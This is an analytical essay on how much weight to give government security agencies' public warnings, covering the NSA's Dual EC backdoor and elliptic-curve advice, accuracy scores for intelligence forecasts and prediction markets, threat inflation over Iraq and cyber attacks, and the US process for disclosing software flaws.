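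Dual EC is based on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding one point to another. Adding a point P to itself k times gives another point, Q. Q is easy to compute from P and k, but when k is large, nobody knows a practical way to find k from P and Q. The standard gave values for P and Q without explaining where they came from. Someone who had chosen k and used it to calculate Q could predict the generator's output, while everyone else would find the generator sound.

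Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in 2007. They could show that a backdoor was possible but not that anyone held k. In September 2013 The New York Times, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the agency had put a backdoor in the standard. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had secretly paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA did not deny the payment but said it would never take a bribe to weaken its customers' protection.

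Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, explain why this backdoor was attractive to the NSA. Even the best mathematicians in Russia or China could not have used it without k, so American users would have stayed safe from everyone except the NSA. Users could in theory generate their own points, but a product had to use the NSA's values to pass the government's validation. The agency's interest therefore conflicted with the security of the people it advised. Its advice was also a recommendation, and people tend to examine recommendations less warily than warnings.

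### The August 2015 announcement

For twenty years the NSA had also encouraged people to use elliptic curves for encryption and signatures. Elliptic curves allow much shorter keys than the older RSA algorithm. At a standards meeting in December 1995, when RSA's supporters were casting doubt on elliptic curves, the NSA's representative left to make a phone call and returned to say that the agency considered the curves secure enough for communications among all US government agencies. In 2003 the NSA paid $25 million for patent licences, and in 2005 it included elliptic curves in Suite B, its list of recommended algorithms.

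In August 2015 the NSA announced that it would move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves, but nobody had built one, and no standard for the replacements existed. Surprisingly, the NSA told organisations that had not yet adopted Suite B to avoid "making a significant expenditure" on doing so. After many queries it issued a revised text that described elliptic curves as "not the long term solution many once hoped it would be". It also dropped the smaller of its two recommended curves, P-256, and kept P-384.

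The mathematicians Neal Koblitz, who helped invent elliptic curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes collected the rival explanations and tested them against the NSA's wording and past conduct.

| Explanation | What Koblitz and Menezes said about it |
|---|---|
| The drafters were careless | Rejected. Committees go over such texts sentence by sentence, and the revision kept the message |
| The NSA can break elliptic curves | Doubtful. Leaked documents gave no sign of it, and outsiders had looked for an attack for 30 years |
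| It knows that quantum computers are near | Doubtful. Its quantum work was only part of a programme costing $79.7 million |
| It can break the replacements and wants people to rush into them | Unlikely. Russian and Chinese experts would probably find the same attacks |
| It can break RSA and wants people to stay with it | Speculative, but likelier than a break of elliptic curves |
| It wanted to stop government agencies from paying for two upgrades (an NSA official's explanation) | Doubtful as the whole story. The agency addressed the general public, and the advice made no sense for companies |
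| It expects RSA to survive quantum computers for longer | Unconvincing. The delay would be too short to plan around |
| It wants Russia and China to waste money on quantum computers | Described without a verdict |
| It wanted to distance itself from elliptic curves after the Dual EC scandal | Plausible. NIST, large contractors and even the NSA's own researchers had no advance notice |

Several of these tests rest on the argument that the NSA would not recommend a system with a weakness that others could find, because its critics would embarrass it and foreign spies would attack American users. Dual EC fits the argument because only the NSA could exploit its weakness. The leaked documents are weaker evidence because they dated from 2013 or earlier and could not rule out a discovery made in the two years before the announcement. Koblitz also had a personal stake in the reputation of elliptic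 curves.

Matthew Green, another cryptographer, wrote in *A riddle wrapped in a curve*, on the blog Cryptography Engineering, that he was most intrigued by a different possibility, a major NSA advance against elliptic curves using ordinary computers. Elliptic-curve keys are so short that even modest progress would endanger them, starting with P-256.

The numbers fit his suspicion. The best public method breaks P-256 in about 2^128 steps, the square root of the number of points on the curve. A method that needed only the cube root would take about 2^85 steps for P-256 and 2^128 for P-384, so an agency that knew of one would drop P-256 and keep P-384. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had published a cube-root method in 2013, but it needed too much preparatory computation to be practical. Koblitz and Menezes thought it conceivable that the NSA had found, or feared, a better version.

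Another, more ordinary explanation was that the agency wanted a bigger safety margin for the coming decades. Suppose a forecaster gave a 5% chance that the NSA had made a secret advance, and thought it twice as likely to drop P-256 with such an advance as without one. The NSA's decision to drop P-256 would then raise the forecast to about 10%. Green wrote that there was no reason to believe such an advance was the cause. He allowed that quantum computing might be progressing faster than in 2013, and doubted that the agency had just been sloppy.

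NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, so the rest of the field has moved in the direction the NSA indicated. That does not show why the agency spoke when it did, or whether it already knew of the weaknesses that AI found in 2026. It is also unclear whether the agency's interests matched those of its listeners. It wanted to protect American secrets from future quantum computers, but organisations that followed its advice and stayed with RSA gained no protection against those computers.

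People can act on such advice without first deciding why the NSA gave it. Bernstein, a fierce critic of the NSA, argued on his blog cr.yp.to (2026) for using a post-quantum method and an elliptic curve together, so that an attacker has to break both. The curve adds 32 bytes to a 1,184-byte post-quantum key. Google and Cloudflare had protected tens of millions of connections with such a pair, using SIKE as the post-quantum method. When researchers broke SIKE, the curve kept the data safe.

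### What the cases have in common

| Advice | Given | Checked in public | Result | Agency's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the DES tables | 1975–77 | 1990–94 | Sound | Mainly with users |
| A 56-bit key is enough | 1975–77 | 1998 | Too short for the cipher's long life | Divided |
| Replace SHA-0 | 1994 | 1998 | Sound | With users |
| Use Dual EC | 2006 | 2007 (suspicion), 2013 (leak) | Backdoor, by most accounts | Against users |
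| Prepare to leave elliptic curves | 2015 | Reason still unknown | Others moved the same way | Unclear |

The NSA's one clear warning about a specific weakness was right, while two of its three assurances that something was good enough turned out badly. This makes sense for an agency that also eavesdrops. It gains nothing by calling a sound system weak unless people move to a weaker one, but false praise keeps them on a system it can break. So it helps to look at what the advice leads people to use. The correction to SHA-0 was a single step that anyone could examine, whereas Dual EC came with two numbers that only the NSA could vouch for.

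An agency's willingness to use its own recommendation is good evidence against a flaw that outsiders could find, but not necessarily against a trapdoor that only the agency can open. Suppose the NSA would recommend a cipher to the Federal Reserve 60% of the time if it were sound, but only 10% of the time if it had a flaw that foreign experts could find. The recommendation then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of a sound cipher, which would raise a 50% probability that the cipher is sound to 86%. If the flaw were a trapdoor to which only the NSA had the key, the agency could recommend the cipher as often as a sound one, and the ratio would be 1.

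The June 2026 signatories advised companies to update their software faster and restrict who can log in. These steps hinder all intruders, including the NSA, so a wish to make spying easier, the motive behind Dual EC, would have given the agencies a reason to stay quiet. But the cryptographic cases are little evidence of whether agencies have a motive to exaggerate a danger.

The SHA-0 announcement was also much easier to check than the June statement. NIST withheld the attack but named the function and published the repair, so Chabaud and Joux could compare the two versions and see what the change prevented. The AI agencies named no model and no type of flaw, so researchers have no similar starting point.

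Five pieces of advice are too few to estimate how often such advice is sound. The list also omits any standard that the NSA strengthened against an attack that is still not publicly known, and any backdoor that nobody has found. Koblitz and Menezes argue that the agency's eavesdropping side gained power over its defensive side after the attacks of September 2001, and that almost all the misconduct Snowden exposed came later. They use this to defend the agency's work in the 1990s, but it also means that its good record on DES and SHA-0 may be a poor guide to its conduct now.

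Open research exposed the flaw in SHA-0 because mathematicians outside the NSA could find it, but it could not settle the case of Dual EC. Researchers could have studied the two published points for decades without learning whether anyone held the number that connected them. The public found out only because Snowden leaked the documents.

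## Scores from large sets of intelligence forecasts

Analysts' forecasts for officials give researchers a much larger sample than famous warnings or advice about ciphers, because a single team can produce hundreds in a few years. These forecasts are the closest thing outsiders have to a track record for people with access to secrets, though they are not public warnings and most concern foreign politics.

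### What the scores measure

Suppose four analysts forecast the same ten events, five of which then happen. Three of the analysts rate the same five events as likely and the other five as unlikely. Four of the likely events happen, and so does one of the unlikely ones. These three differ only in the probabilities they give. The fourth analyst gives every event a 50% probability.

| Analyst | Probability for the likely five | Probability for the unlikely five | Brier score |
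|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Accurate | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Rash | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an accurate analyst gives each of ten events an 80 percent chance, and eight of them happen. Those eight each add 0.04 and the other two each add 0.64, for a total of 1.6, or 0.16 per event.

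This analyst has perfect calibration, because 80% of the events rated at 80% happened, and 20% of those rated at 20%. The undecided analyst is perfectly calibrated too, since half of all the events happened, but has no discrimination, which is the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't. The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

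Uncertainty, here 0.25, is the score an analyst would get by giving every event the average rate. The first three analysts lower that score by 0.09 by sorting the events into more and less likely groups. The timid and rash analysts then each add 0.04 by attaching the wrong probabilities to those groups.

Discrimination matters more to a reader than calibration. A reader who learns that the timid analyst's 60% means 80% can correct the figure, but can't correct bad sorting without new information. Discrimination also determines the likelihood ratio. The analysts in this example call an event likely four times in five if it is going to happen and one time in five if it isn't, so the ratio is 4.

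### 1,514 Canadian forecasts

The best results come from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, the Canadian government's strategic analysis unit, between March 2005 and December 2011. Unusually, these analysts put a number out of 10 beside their forecasts in internal versions of their reports, so a 9 meant a 90% chance, but left the numbers out of the finished versions.

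The reports contained 3,881 judgements. Mandel and Barnes set aside explanations and conditional forecasts, which left 2,315 forecasts. Analysts had given numerical probabilities for 1,943 of those. Two experts from outside the division then judged whether each event had happened. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both judged, and found a clear outcome for 1,562 of the 1,943. Mandel and Barnes dropped another 48, mostly because teams had made them, and scored the remaining 1,514.

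The analysts' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who gave every event the average rate. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. The best political experts in an earlier study by psychologist Philip Tetlock explained about 20%, though on different questions.

When the analysts were badly calibrated, they were usually underconfident. Mandel and Barnes found that reading the analysts' 60% as 75%, 75% as 90% and 90% as certainty cut the typical gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They advised other agencies to study their own forecasts before applying the same correction.

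Many of the questions may have been easy. Mandel and Barnes print one forecast that two countries were very unlikely to decide on an offensive war in the next six months. Most countries don't start a war in any given six months, so a newspaper reader could have made the same forecast. Easy questions also tend to make people underconfident, which would explain why the analysts were. Mandel and Barnes reply that the analysts were more underconfident on the questions that experts rated harder, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. That counts against easiness as the cause of the underconfidence, but easy questions could still help explain the 94%. The harder questions were only harder than others in the set, and nobody without access to secret information forecast the same events for comparison.

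If the analysts were wrong at the same rate about events that happened and events that didn't, a forecast above 50% from this unit had a likelihood ratio of about 16, enough to raise a 20% prior to 80%. That increase is too large for anyone who follows the news and has already taken into account the public facts the analysts used.

The Canadian analysts also had to defend each forecast to a manager, and they usually consulted other officials. Without such checks, security officials are much more overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges, who made 63,130 judgements. Statements that they rated 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time. Almost all of them (96%) would have scored better if they had been less certain about everything,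 and they were especially prone to believing things that were false.

Friedman's participants answered survey questions in class, so the results describe officials' instincts, not the reports their agencies issue. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. The contrast with Canada suggests that review by colleagues corrects much of this overconfidence, but outsiders can't tell how much review a public warning has had.

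### Scoring forecasts made in words

Most agencies don't attach numbers to their forecasts, even internally. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) devised a way to score such forecasts, described in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. They listed the events that a document forecasts and asked several readers what probability its words implied for each, regardless of what the readers themselves believed. Other people, who had not seen the document, judged whether each event had happened. The average of the readers' probabilities served as the forecast.

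Lehner and colleagues tried the method on 14 documents. Nine came from the private intelligence firm Stratfor and three from Jane's, a publisher of military information. The other two were the declassified key judgements of US National Intelligence Estimates, one on terrorism and one on Iraq's stability. Some of the wording was hard to interpret. For example, the Iraq estimate described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the implied probability that Turkey would do so at 70%, 30% and 50%, and the two people who checked the outcome disagreed about whether it had.

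Lehner and colleagues could determine the outcomes of 187 of the 237 events. The average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.356, not much better than the 0.5 from always forecasting 50%. Readers of the Iraq estimate inferred nearly the same average probability for events that happened (62%) as for events that didn't (58%). But the documents as a whole were reasonably well calibrated. Of the 51 events that readers put at about 90%, 80% happened.

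Lehner and colleagues attribute the poor discrimination to how writers choose their topics. Analysts writing short documents for busy officials leave out the obvious and prefer to describe what will probably happen rather than what probably won't. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster assigns probabilities to 100 events but reveals only ten of them, all close to 75%. The average error on those ten will be about 0.37 and the discrimination close to zero, however well the forecaster does on all 100.

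### A classified market against the agencies' reports

From the early 2010s, US intelligence staff could also forecast on a prediction market inside their classified network. They used points to trade shares in possible answers to questions, and the price of a share served as the crowd's probability for that answer. Thousands of people joined, and several hundred took part regularly.

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared this market with 41 confidential reports that groups of expert analysts had written between October 2012 and May 2014. The reports represented the consensus of several agencies. Stastny and Lehner turned statements in them into 99 questions and posted these on the market. Five experienced analysts inferred the probabilities from the reports, as in the 2012 method.

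The average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the reports. Both were poorly calibrated.

| Probability given | Reports: number of questions | Reports: share that happened | Market: number of questions | Market: share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
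| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

Of the 99 events, 18 happened. Readers of the reports had inferred a probability above 60% for 29 events, and 11 of those happened. So readers gave these high probabilities to 61% of the events that happened and 22% of those that didn't, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. That is close to the ratio of 3 for the hypothetical cautious agency, and it would raise a 20% prior to 41%. The same calculation for the market gives a ratio of about 4. With so few events, both ratios could easily be far off.

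Fresher news does not fully explain the market's lead. Stastny and Lehner usually posted the questions more than a month after the report came out, but the market's advantage was largest where the delay was shortest. The lead also did not come from precise questions that went beyond what the analysts meant. The reports' average error was 0.427 on the 28 questions that kept their own vague phrases and 0.412 on the precise ones.

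Giving every event an 18% chance, the rate at which the events actually happened, would have produced an average error of 0.30, the same as the market's. Nobody could have known that rate beforehand, but the comparison shows how much accuracy both sets of forecasts lost by overestimating how many events would happen.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, objected that the five readers had not really measured the reports' accuracy. They had written down their own forecasts before reading each report, and the readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports. The average Brier scores for the two sets of forecasts correlated at 0.98 across the five readers. Mandel also found that the readers' own forecasts, made alone, were about as accurate as the market's, with Brier scores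 of 0.194 and 0.188.

In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied that two forecasts of the same events will correlate even if neither influences the other. Someone who guesses next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copies a weather site's figures will find that the two lists agree, because both have warm summers. Lehner and Stastny compared each reader's own forecasts with what other readers inferred, and estimated that the readers' opinions accounted for about 12% of the variation in the inferred probabilities. They also argued that a report is only as accurate as its readers' understanding of it. This seems the right standard for a public warning, since the public has only the wording to go on.

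### Did amateurs beat analysts with secrets by 30%?

The government-funded Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of members of the public to forecast world events. In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that its best amateur forecasters had outperformed the average intelligence analyst by about 30%, although the analysts could read intercepts. People have repeated the figure ever since, often as a claim about superforecasters, the top 2% of the volunteers each year.

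The measurement behind it is narrower. Seth Goldstein, who managed the research programme for the intelligence community's research agency, and his colleagues compared the project with the classified market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company that grew out of the project, report that its best method was 34.7% more accurate. If the classified market had a Brier score of 0.20, for example, that method's would have been 0.13. They also point out that fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, and they say they do not know what data he had seen.

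*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), written for the consultancy Arb Research, argues that the comparison between volunteers and analysts confused differences between the people with differences in how their forecasts were combined. The project's winning method, which beat the analysts, took the volunteers' latest forecasts, gave more weight to volunteers with better records, and pushed the combined figure towards 0 or 100%. The analysts' forecasts were combined only through a fairly thinly traded market. When the volunteers also traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

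Goldstein's team also chose the winning method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it. The volunteers were a mixture of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. Goldstein and colleagues at first described the winners as superforecasters, and corrected this after a reader challenged them. Nobody has tested superforecasters alone against the classified market. The closest comparison comes from Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who report that in the following year superforecasters trading in their own market did about as well as the winning method on the same questions.

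In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, AI Impacts quotes a project member who said superforecasters beat the classified market by 25 or 30%, and the project's own public market by about the same amount. If both figures are right, the public and classified markets performed about equally, as Arb found.

### What secret access added

Equal scores for two markets, one with secrets and one without, suggest that the secrets helped little on those questions. But the classified market had fewer possible traders, and markets work badly when few people trade, so the secrets might still have helped. A commenter on the post by technicalities and colleagues noted that analysts chose their own questions, so some may have been forecasting for fun outside their specialty, such as a Horn of Africa specialist forecasting the price of the rouble.

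The questions also favoured outsiders. Administrators of the classified market settled them mainly from news reports by outlets such as the BBC and Reuters, so the questions were usually about events that journalists would cover. Access to secrets should help most on questions that the news rarely covers, such as who hacked a company or what an unreleased AI model can do. No one has published scores for cleared and uncleared forecasters on such questions.

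Stastny and Lehner's readers could revise their own forecasts after finishing a secret report. When they moved towards the report's conclusion, they became more accurate 72 times and less accurate 81 times. When they moved away from it, they became more accurate 32 times out of 37. In those cases they seem to have learned from the analysis of causes and then disagreed with the forecast. Part of this improvement may be luck, because most of the events didn't happen and any downward revision was likely to help. But if a report's evidence and reasoning are more useful than its conclusion, the public gets the less useful part, because a public warning usually contains only the conclusion.

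### From internal forecasts to public warnings

The June statement's claim about "months" would not have counted towards the Canadian analysts' 94%. That figure excludes forecasts that used words such as "could" or "might", which the analysts had not given a number, and forecasts too vague to settle. When Mandel and Barnes put the unnumbered forecasts back in as 50% guesses, the Brier score worsened only from 0.074 to 0.097. But a forecast worth no more than a 50% guess gives the reader no information. The good scores apply to numbered, checkable forecasts, which agencies seldom publish.

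Agencies also choose which forecasts to publish. If they chose by probability alone, say by publishing everything above 75%, their warnings would come true about as often as a well-calibrated analyst expected. They probably also choose by how alarming the subject is, which can make their warnings come true less often than that. Suppose analysts give an 80% probability to each of 100 events, and 80 of them happen, including only 10 of the 20 most alarming and 70 of the other 80. The analysts are perfectly calibrated across the whole set, but if the agency publishes only the 20 most alarming forecasts, its warnings come true half the time. Nobody could detect this from scores for the whole set.

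The short history of AI is another reason to expect worse scores. Friedman describes a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, which were very overconfident at first and improved over time. In the Canadian unit, senior analysts, usually those with more than four years' experience there, discriminated better than junior ones. Few analysts can have studied the abilities of frontier models for that long, and the models they started with are now obsolete. However, one group of researchers thought that expertise might matter more in machine learning than in politics, though with only 40% confidence. If so, an agency with good engineers and access to unreleased models could have an advantage over the public that forecasts on political questions would not show.

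Governments have experimented with forecasting platforms for years. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed several, including the British government's Cosmic Bazaar, and recommended making probabilities and forecasts part of analysts' normal work. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, May 2026) still made a similar case to US agencies, presenting forecasting as an addition to existing methods. The Swedish Defence Research Agency has gone further with Glimt, a platform that sends the forecasts of 20,000 volunteers to Ukrainian intelligence, according to a column in the Jewish World Review. Scores from such platforms measure how well their participants forecast, not how accurate an agency's own warnings are.

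An agency could score those itself, but US agencies have traditionally resisted collecting data on their accuracy, Friedman writes, for fear of exposing analysts to too much criticism. Lehner and Stastny suggest the simpler step of asking colleagues what probability they infer from a draft before it goes out, and tightening the wording if they disagree. In their study, readers of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them had answered.

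## Pressures to overstate and to understate

Scores for internal forecasts measure how well analysts judge, but officials who answer to ministers, defend budgets and run secret operations choose which judgements to publish and how strongly to word them. These officials have incentives both to raise alarm and to stay silent. A forecaster who knows which incentives were stronger when an agency made a public statement can adjust for them.

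### Why agencies overstate

Agencies suffer more for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm. Lord Butler, who led the British review of the Iraq intelligence, said at its launch, "When attacks on UK interests are not foreseen, intelligence gets the blame", while nobody hears about the attacks agencies stop. The Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004) reprints the statement.

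Suppose missing a threat is nine times as bad for an agency as raising a false alarm. The agency then does best to warn whenever it thinks a threat is more than 10% likely, because at 10% a one-in-ten chance of the larger harm balances a nine-in-ten chance of the smaller one. Suppose also that its probabilities are well calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If it warned only above 50%, it would warn about 75% of real threats and 25% of unreal ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. By warning above 10%, it warns about 99% of real threats and 81% of unreal ones, a ratio of only 1.2. Its silence becomes very informative, though, because only 5% of the threats it does not warn about are real.

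An agency that warns of even unlikely attacks, because missing one would hurt it more than a false alarm, isn't lying. The public may want it to behave this way, since a missed attack also harms the country more than a false alarm does. But a reader learns little from its warning about how probable the danger is.

A recent underestimate strengthens the incentive to overstate. British and American assessors underestimated Iraq's weapons before the 1991 war. The Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation, quotes Butler's finding that the British assessors then judged Iraqi declarations by a different burden of proof, which inclined them towards worst-case estimates. Something similar could happen with AI. AISI, the British testing institute, found within three months that AI's cyber abilities were growing faster than it had estimated, which gives its analysts a reason to estimate higher next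 time.

Warnings also support budgets and authority. A chapter published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that favours a smaller military, argues that US security policies mainly benefit a few groups, which promote themselves by inflating threats. The costs are spread across everyone else, so few people organise against the policies. Governments also exaggerate to get people to act. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, describes a "long tradition of overstatement" when leaders prepare the public for sacrifice. The June 2026 signatories were asking company boards for money and effort.

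### Threat inflation over Iraq

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence warrants. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives four signs that separate it from ordinary caution:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible;
- worst-case claims on many questions that have little to do with each other;
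- stricter standards for reassuring intelligence than for alarming intelligence;
- circular arguments, such as citing Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

Kaufmann found four signs of threat inflation in the American case for the 2003 Iraq war: claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, a consistent pattern of worst-case claims, double standards in judging intelligence, and circular arguments. Outsiders can look for the worst-case pattern and the circular arguments in the text of a warning, but they need the evidence to judge the other two. The June signatories wrote that AI would also help defenders, so their warning doesn't consist only of worst cases.

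Kaufmann mainly blames politicians, arguing that senior officials had settled on a policy and chose assessments for their political usefulness. For example, the agencies judged in October 2002 that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States with banned weapons unless provoked. President Bush and his colleagues kept describing such an attack as a risk the country could not take, and polls late that year found that 70 to 90% of Americans expected one sooner or later. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October, and none questioned the claims about Saddam's intentions or a nuclear threat.

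The press, independent experts and the opposition are supposed to correct such claims. Kaufmann thinks they failed because the White House controlled which intelligence came out and had more authority than its critics, whatever evidence the critics had. In his view, it also changed the question from whether Iraq might attack its neighbours to whether it might attack Americans, and the shock of September 2001 made people less sceptical. Krebs and Kaufmann debated rival explanations in *Selling the Market Short?* (2005). Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz later observed that many prominent Democrats had shied away from criticising a popular president.

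Kaufmann went too far in clearing the agencies, which were wrong about nearly every Iraqi weapon. But the conclusion about Saddam's intentions shows that politicians can inflate a threat even when the analysts' judgement on that point is moderate. Readers of a public warning can't easily tell whether politicians or analysts chose its tone.

### Cyber warnings before frontier AI

Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, argued that American warnings about cyber attacks were repeating the pattern of the warnings about Iraq. They worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and opposed the internet regulation that the cyber warnings were meant to justify. They criticised a commission of politicians, former officials, academics and industry figures that had received classified briefings and reported in 2008 that the United States was losing a hidden battle in cyberspace.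 Its published evidence was some espionage cases and the fact that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compared probing to checking whether a door is locked, which any amateur can do.

They were harder on *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake. Clarke and Knake wrote that a foreign state could cause blackouts, refinery explosions and thousands of deaths within fifteen minutes. They blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil, but three investigations there had traced it to soot and dust on power line insulators. They also suggested that the Russians had held back their best weapons, which would explain why nobody had seen them. That argument treats missing evidence as support, as some analysts treated Iraq's denials.

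Officials can also make one source look like two. In September 2002 The New York Times reported, citing anonymous officials, that Iraq was buying tubes for a nuclear programme. Vice President Cheney then cited the newspaper on television. Brito and Watkins describe a similar case from 2009 and 2010. The Wall Street Journal reported, again citing anonymous officials, that foreign hackers had got into the electricity grid, and a reviewer then treated the report as support for Clarke and Knake's claims.

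Brito and Watkins advised the public to "trust but verify". Their model for this was Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Researchers could take its code apart, so nobody had to rely on an official's word. Brito and Watkins added that one such weapon shows only that these attacks are possible, not how likely anyone is to black out a country.

In Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, the security researcher Jeremy Epstein defended the warnings about cyber threats. He wrote that nobody demands a public count of foreign spies before paying for the CIA, so it makes no sense to demand public figures before defending networks. He compared the situation to a house whose doorknob rattles thousands of times a day, which he took as a sign of a bad neighbourhood. He admitted that defence contractors were chasing cyber budgets and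 that officials classified too much, but said researchers had been discussing the problem long before the contractors arrived. He also argued that an attacker can deliberately cause anything that can happen by accident, including a blackout.

Epstein was right about that. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The national catastrophe that Clarke and Knake described has not happened, so the sceptics were right to doubt the predicted scale. The warnings overstated a real danger, as often happens when officials have a motive to exaggerate but also have real information.

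### What the Iraq inquiries found about pressure

The WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded that American analysts had not made or changed any judgement because of political pressure. Every analyst it asked said so. The CIA's ombudsman for politicisation, an official who investigates complaints of political bias, agreed, though he thought the Iraq analysts had been under more pressure to produce a great deal quickly for very senior people than any others in the agency's history. Analysts had three weeks to draft the October 2002 estimate, for example.

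The commission did find a climate that favoured the consensus. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre said that managers rewarded work that fitted it and discouraged work that didn't. The Energy Department's experts thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets, but the department still endorsed the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One of its analysts denied any political pressure, then said that the department "did not want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq wasn't.

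Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission's report contradicted its conclusion. Near the end of the Iraq chapter, the commissioners describe an analyst who told his managers that Curveball, the main source on biological weapons, had made up his story. His office director accused him of "making waves", and he later had to leave the weapons centre. Another analyst, who pressed for a new assessment of chemical weapons, also had to leave. These events happened after the invasion, so they are better evidence that managers resisted admitting mistakes than that politicians caused them.

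The commission's finding also has limits. Its evidence came largely from the analysts, who would have been admitting misconduct if they said they had bent a judgement, and who may not have noticed themselves doing it. Their testimony is fairly good evidence that nobody gave them orders, but weaker evidence that they didn't anticipate what their superiors wanted. The president had not authorised the commission to examine how politicians used the intelligence, which was Kaufmann's subject.

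Butler's review likewise found no deliberate distortion, and no sign that policy concerns had influenced the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which writes Britain's joint intelligence assessments. It did criticise the public dossier of September 2002. The government wanted a document to support its policy, and the JIC took responsibility for the text to keep it accurate. But the dossier left out the JIC's warnings about how little intelligence there was. Because the dossier carried the committee's name, Butler said, "more weight was placed on the intelligence than it could bear". The Iraq Inquiry agreed that it was a mistake to combine an assessment with the case for a policy.

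The June 2026 statement is the same kind of mixture, a call to action with a forecast inside it.

### Why agencies understate

Agencies often say less than they know to protect a source, and officials may also keep a warning mild to avoid panic, which can backfire. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people panicked for lack of details in December 2026, when US officials said AI companies had found weaknesses in some widely used encryption but would not say which. He feared that a rushed replacement of the encryption would cost far more than a planned one and knock out important systems.

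Agencies can also gain when a weakness stays open. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and foreigners and Americans use much the same software. A flaw in a common program can let the agency into a foreign ministry, but it can also let other intruders into American hospitals. GCHQ has the same conflict because the NCSC is part of it. In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive work into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its spying and defensive work in 2016, then created a new cyber security directorate in 2019, which David Imbordino led when he signed the June statement.

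The US government decides whether to reveal a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the interests that different departments have in the decision. The White House published the rules in a charter in November 2017:

1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public and the product's maker submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, and any with an interest in the flaw have five working days to say so.
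3. They discuss how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how useful it is for spying or police work, and how much harm secrecy could do to American companies and relations with allies.
4. If they disagree, a board from about ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. The government tells the maker, gives users limited advice, or keeps the flaw secret and reconsiders every year.

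The charter favours disclosure in most cases but allows exceptions, for example when a foreign partner supplied the flaw on condition of secrecy. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but that percentage doesn't show how serious the withheld flaws were. According to press reports, the agency spent years exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Windows with a tool called EternalBlue. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, hackers published the tool in April, and WannaCry used it to spread in May. Soghoian argues that the whole process is tilted towards secrecy. He adds that only people with access to secrets know whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses that AI companies reported in 2026.

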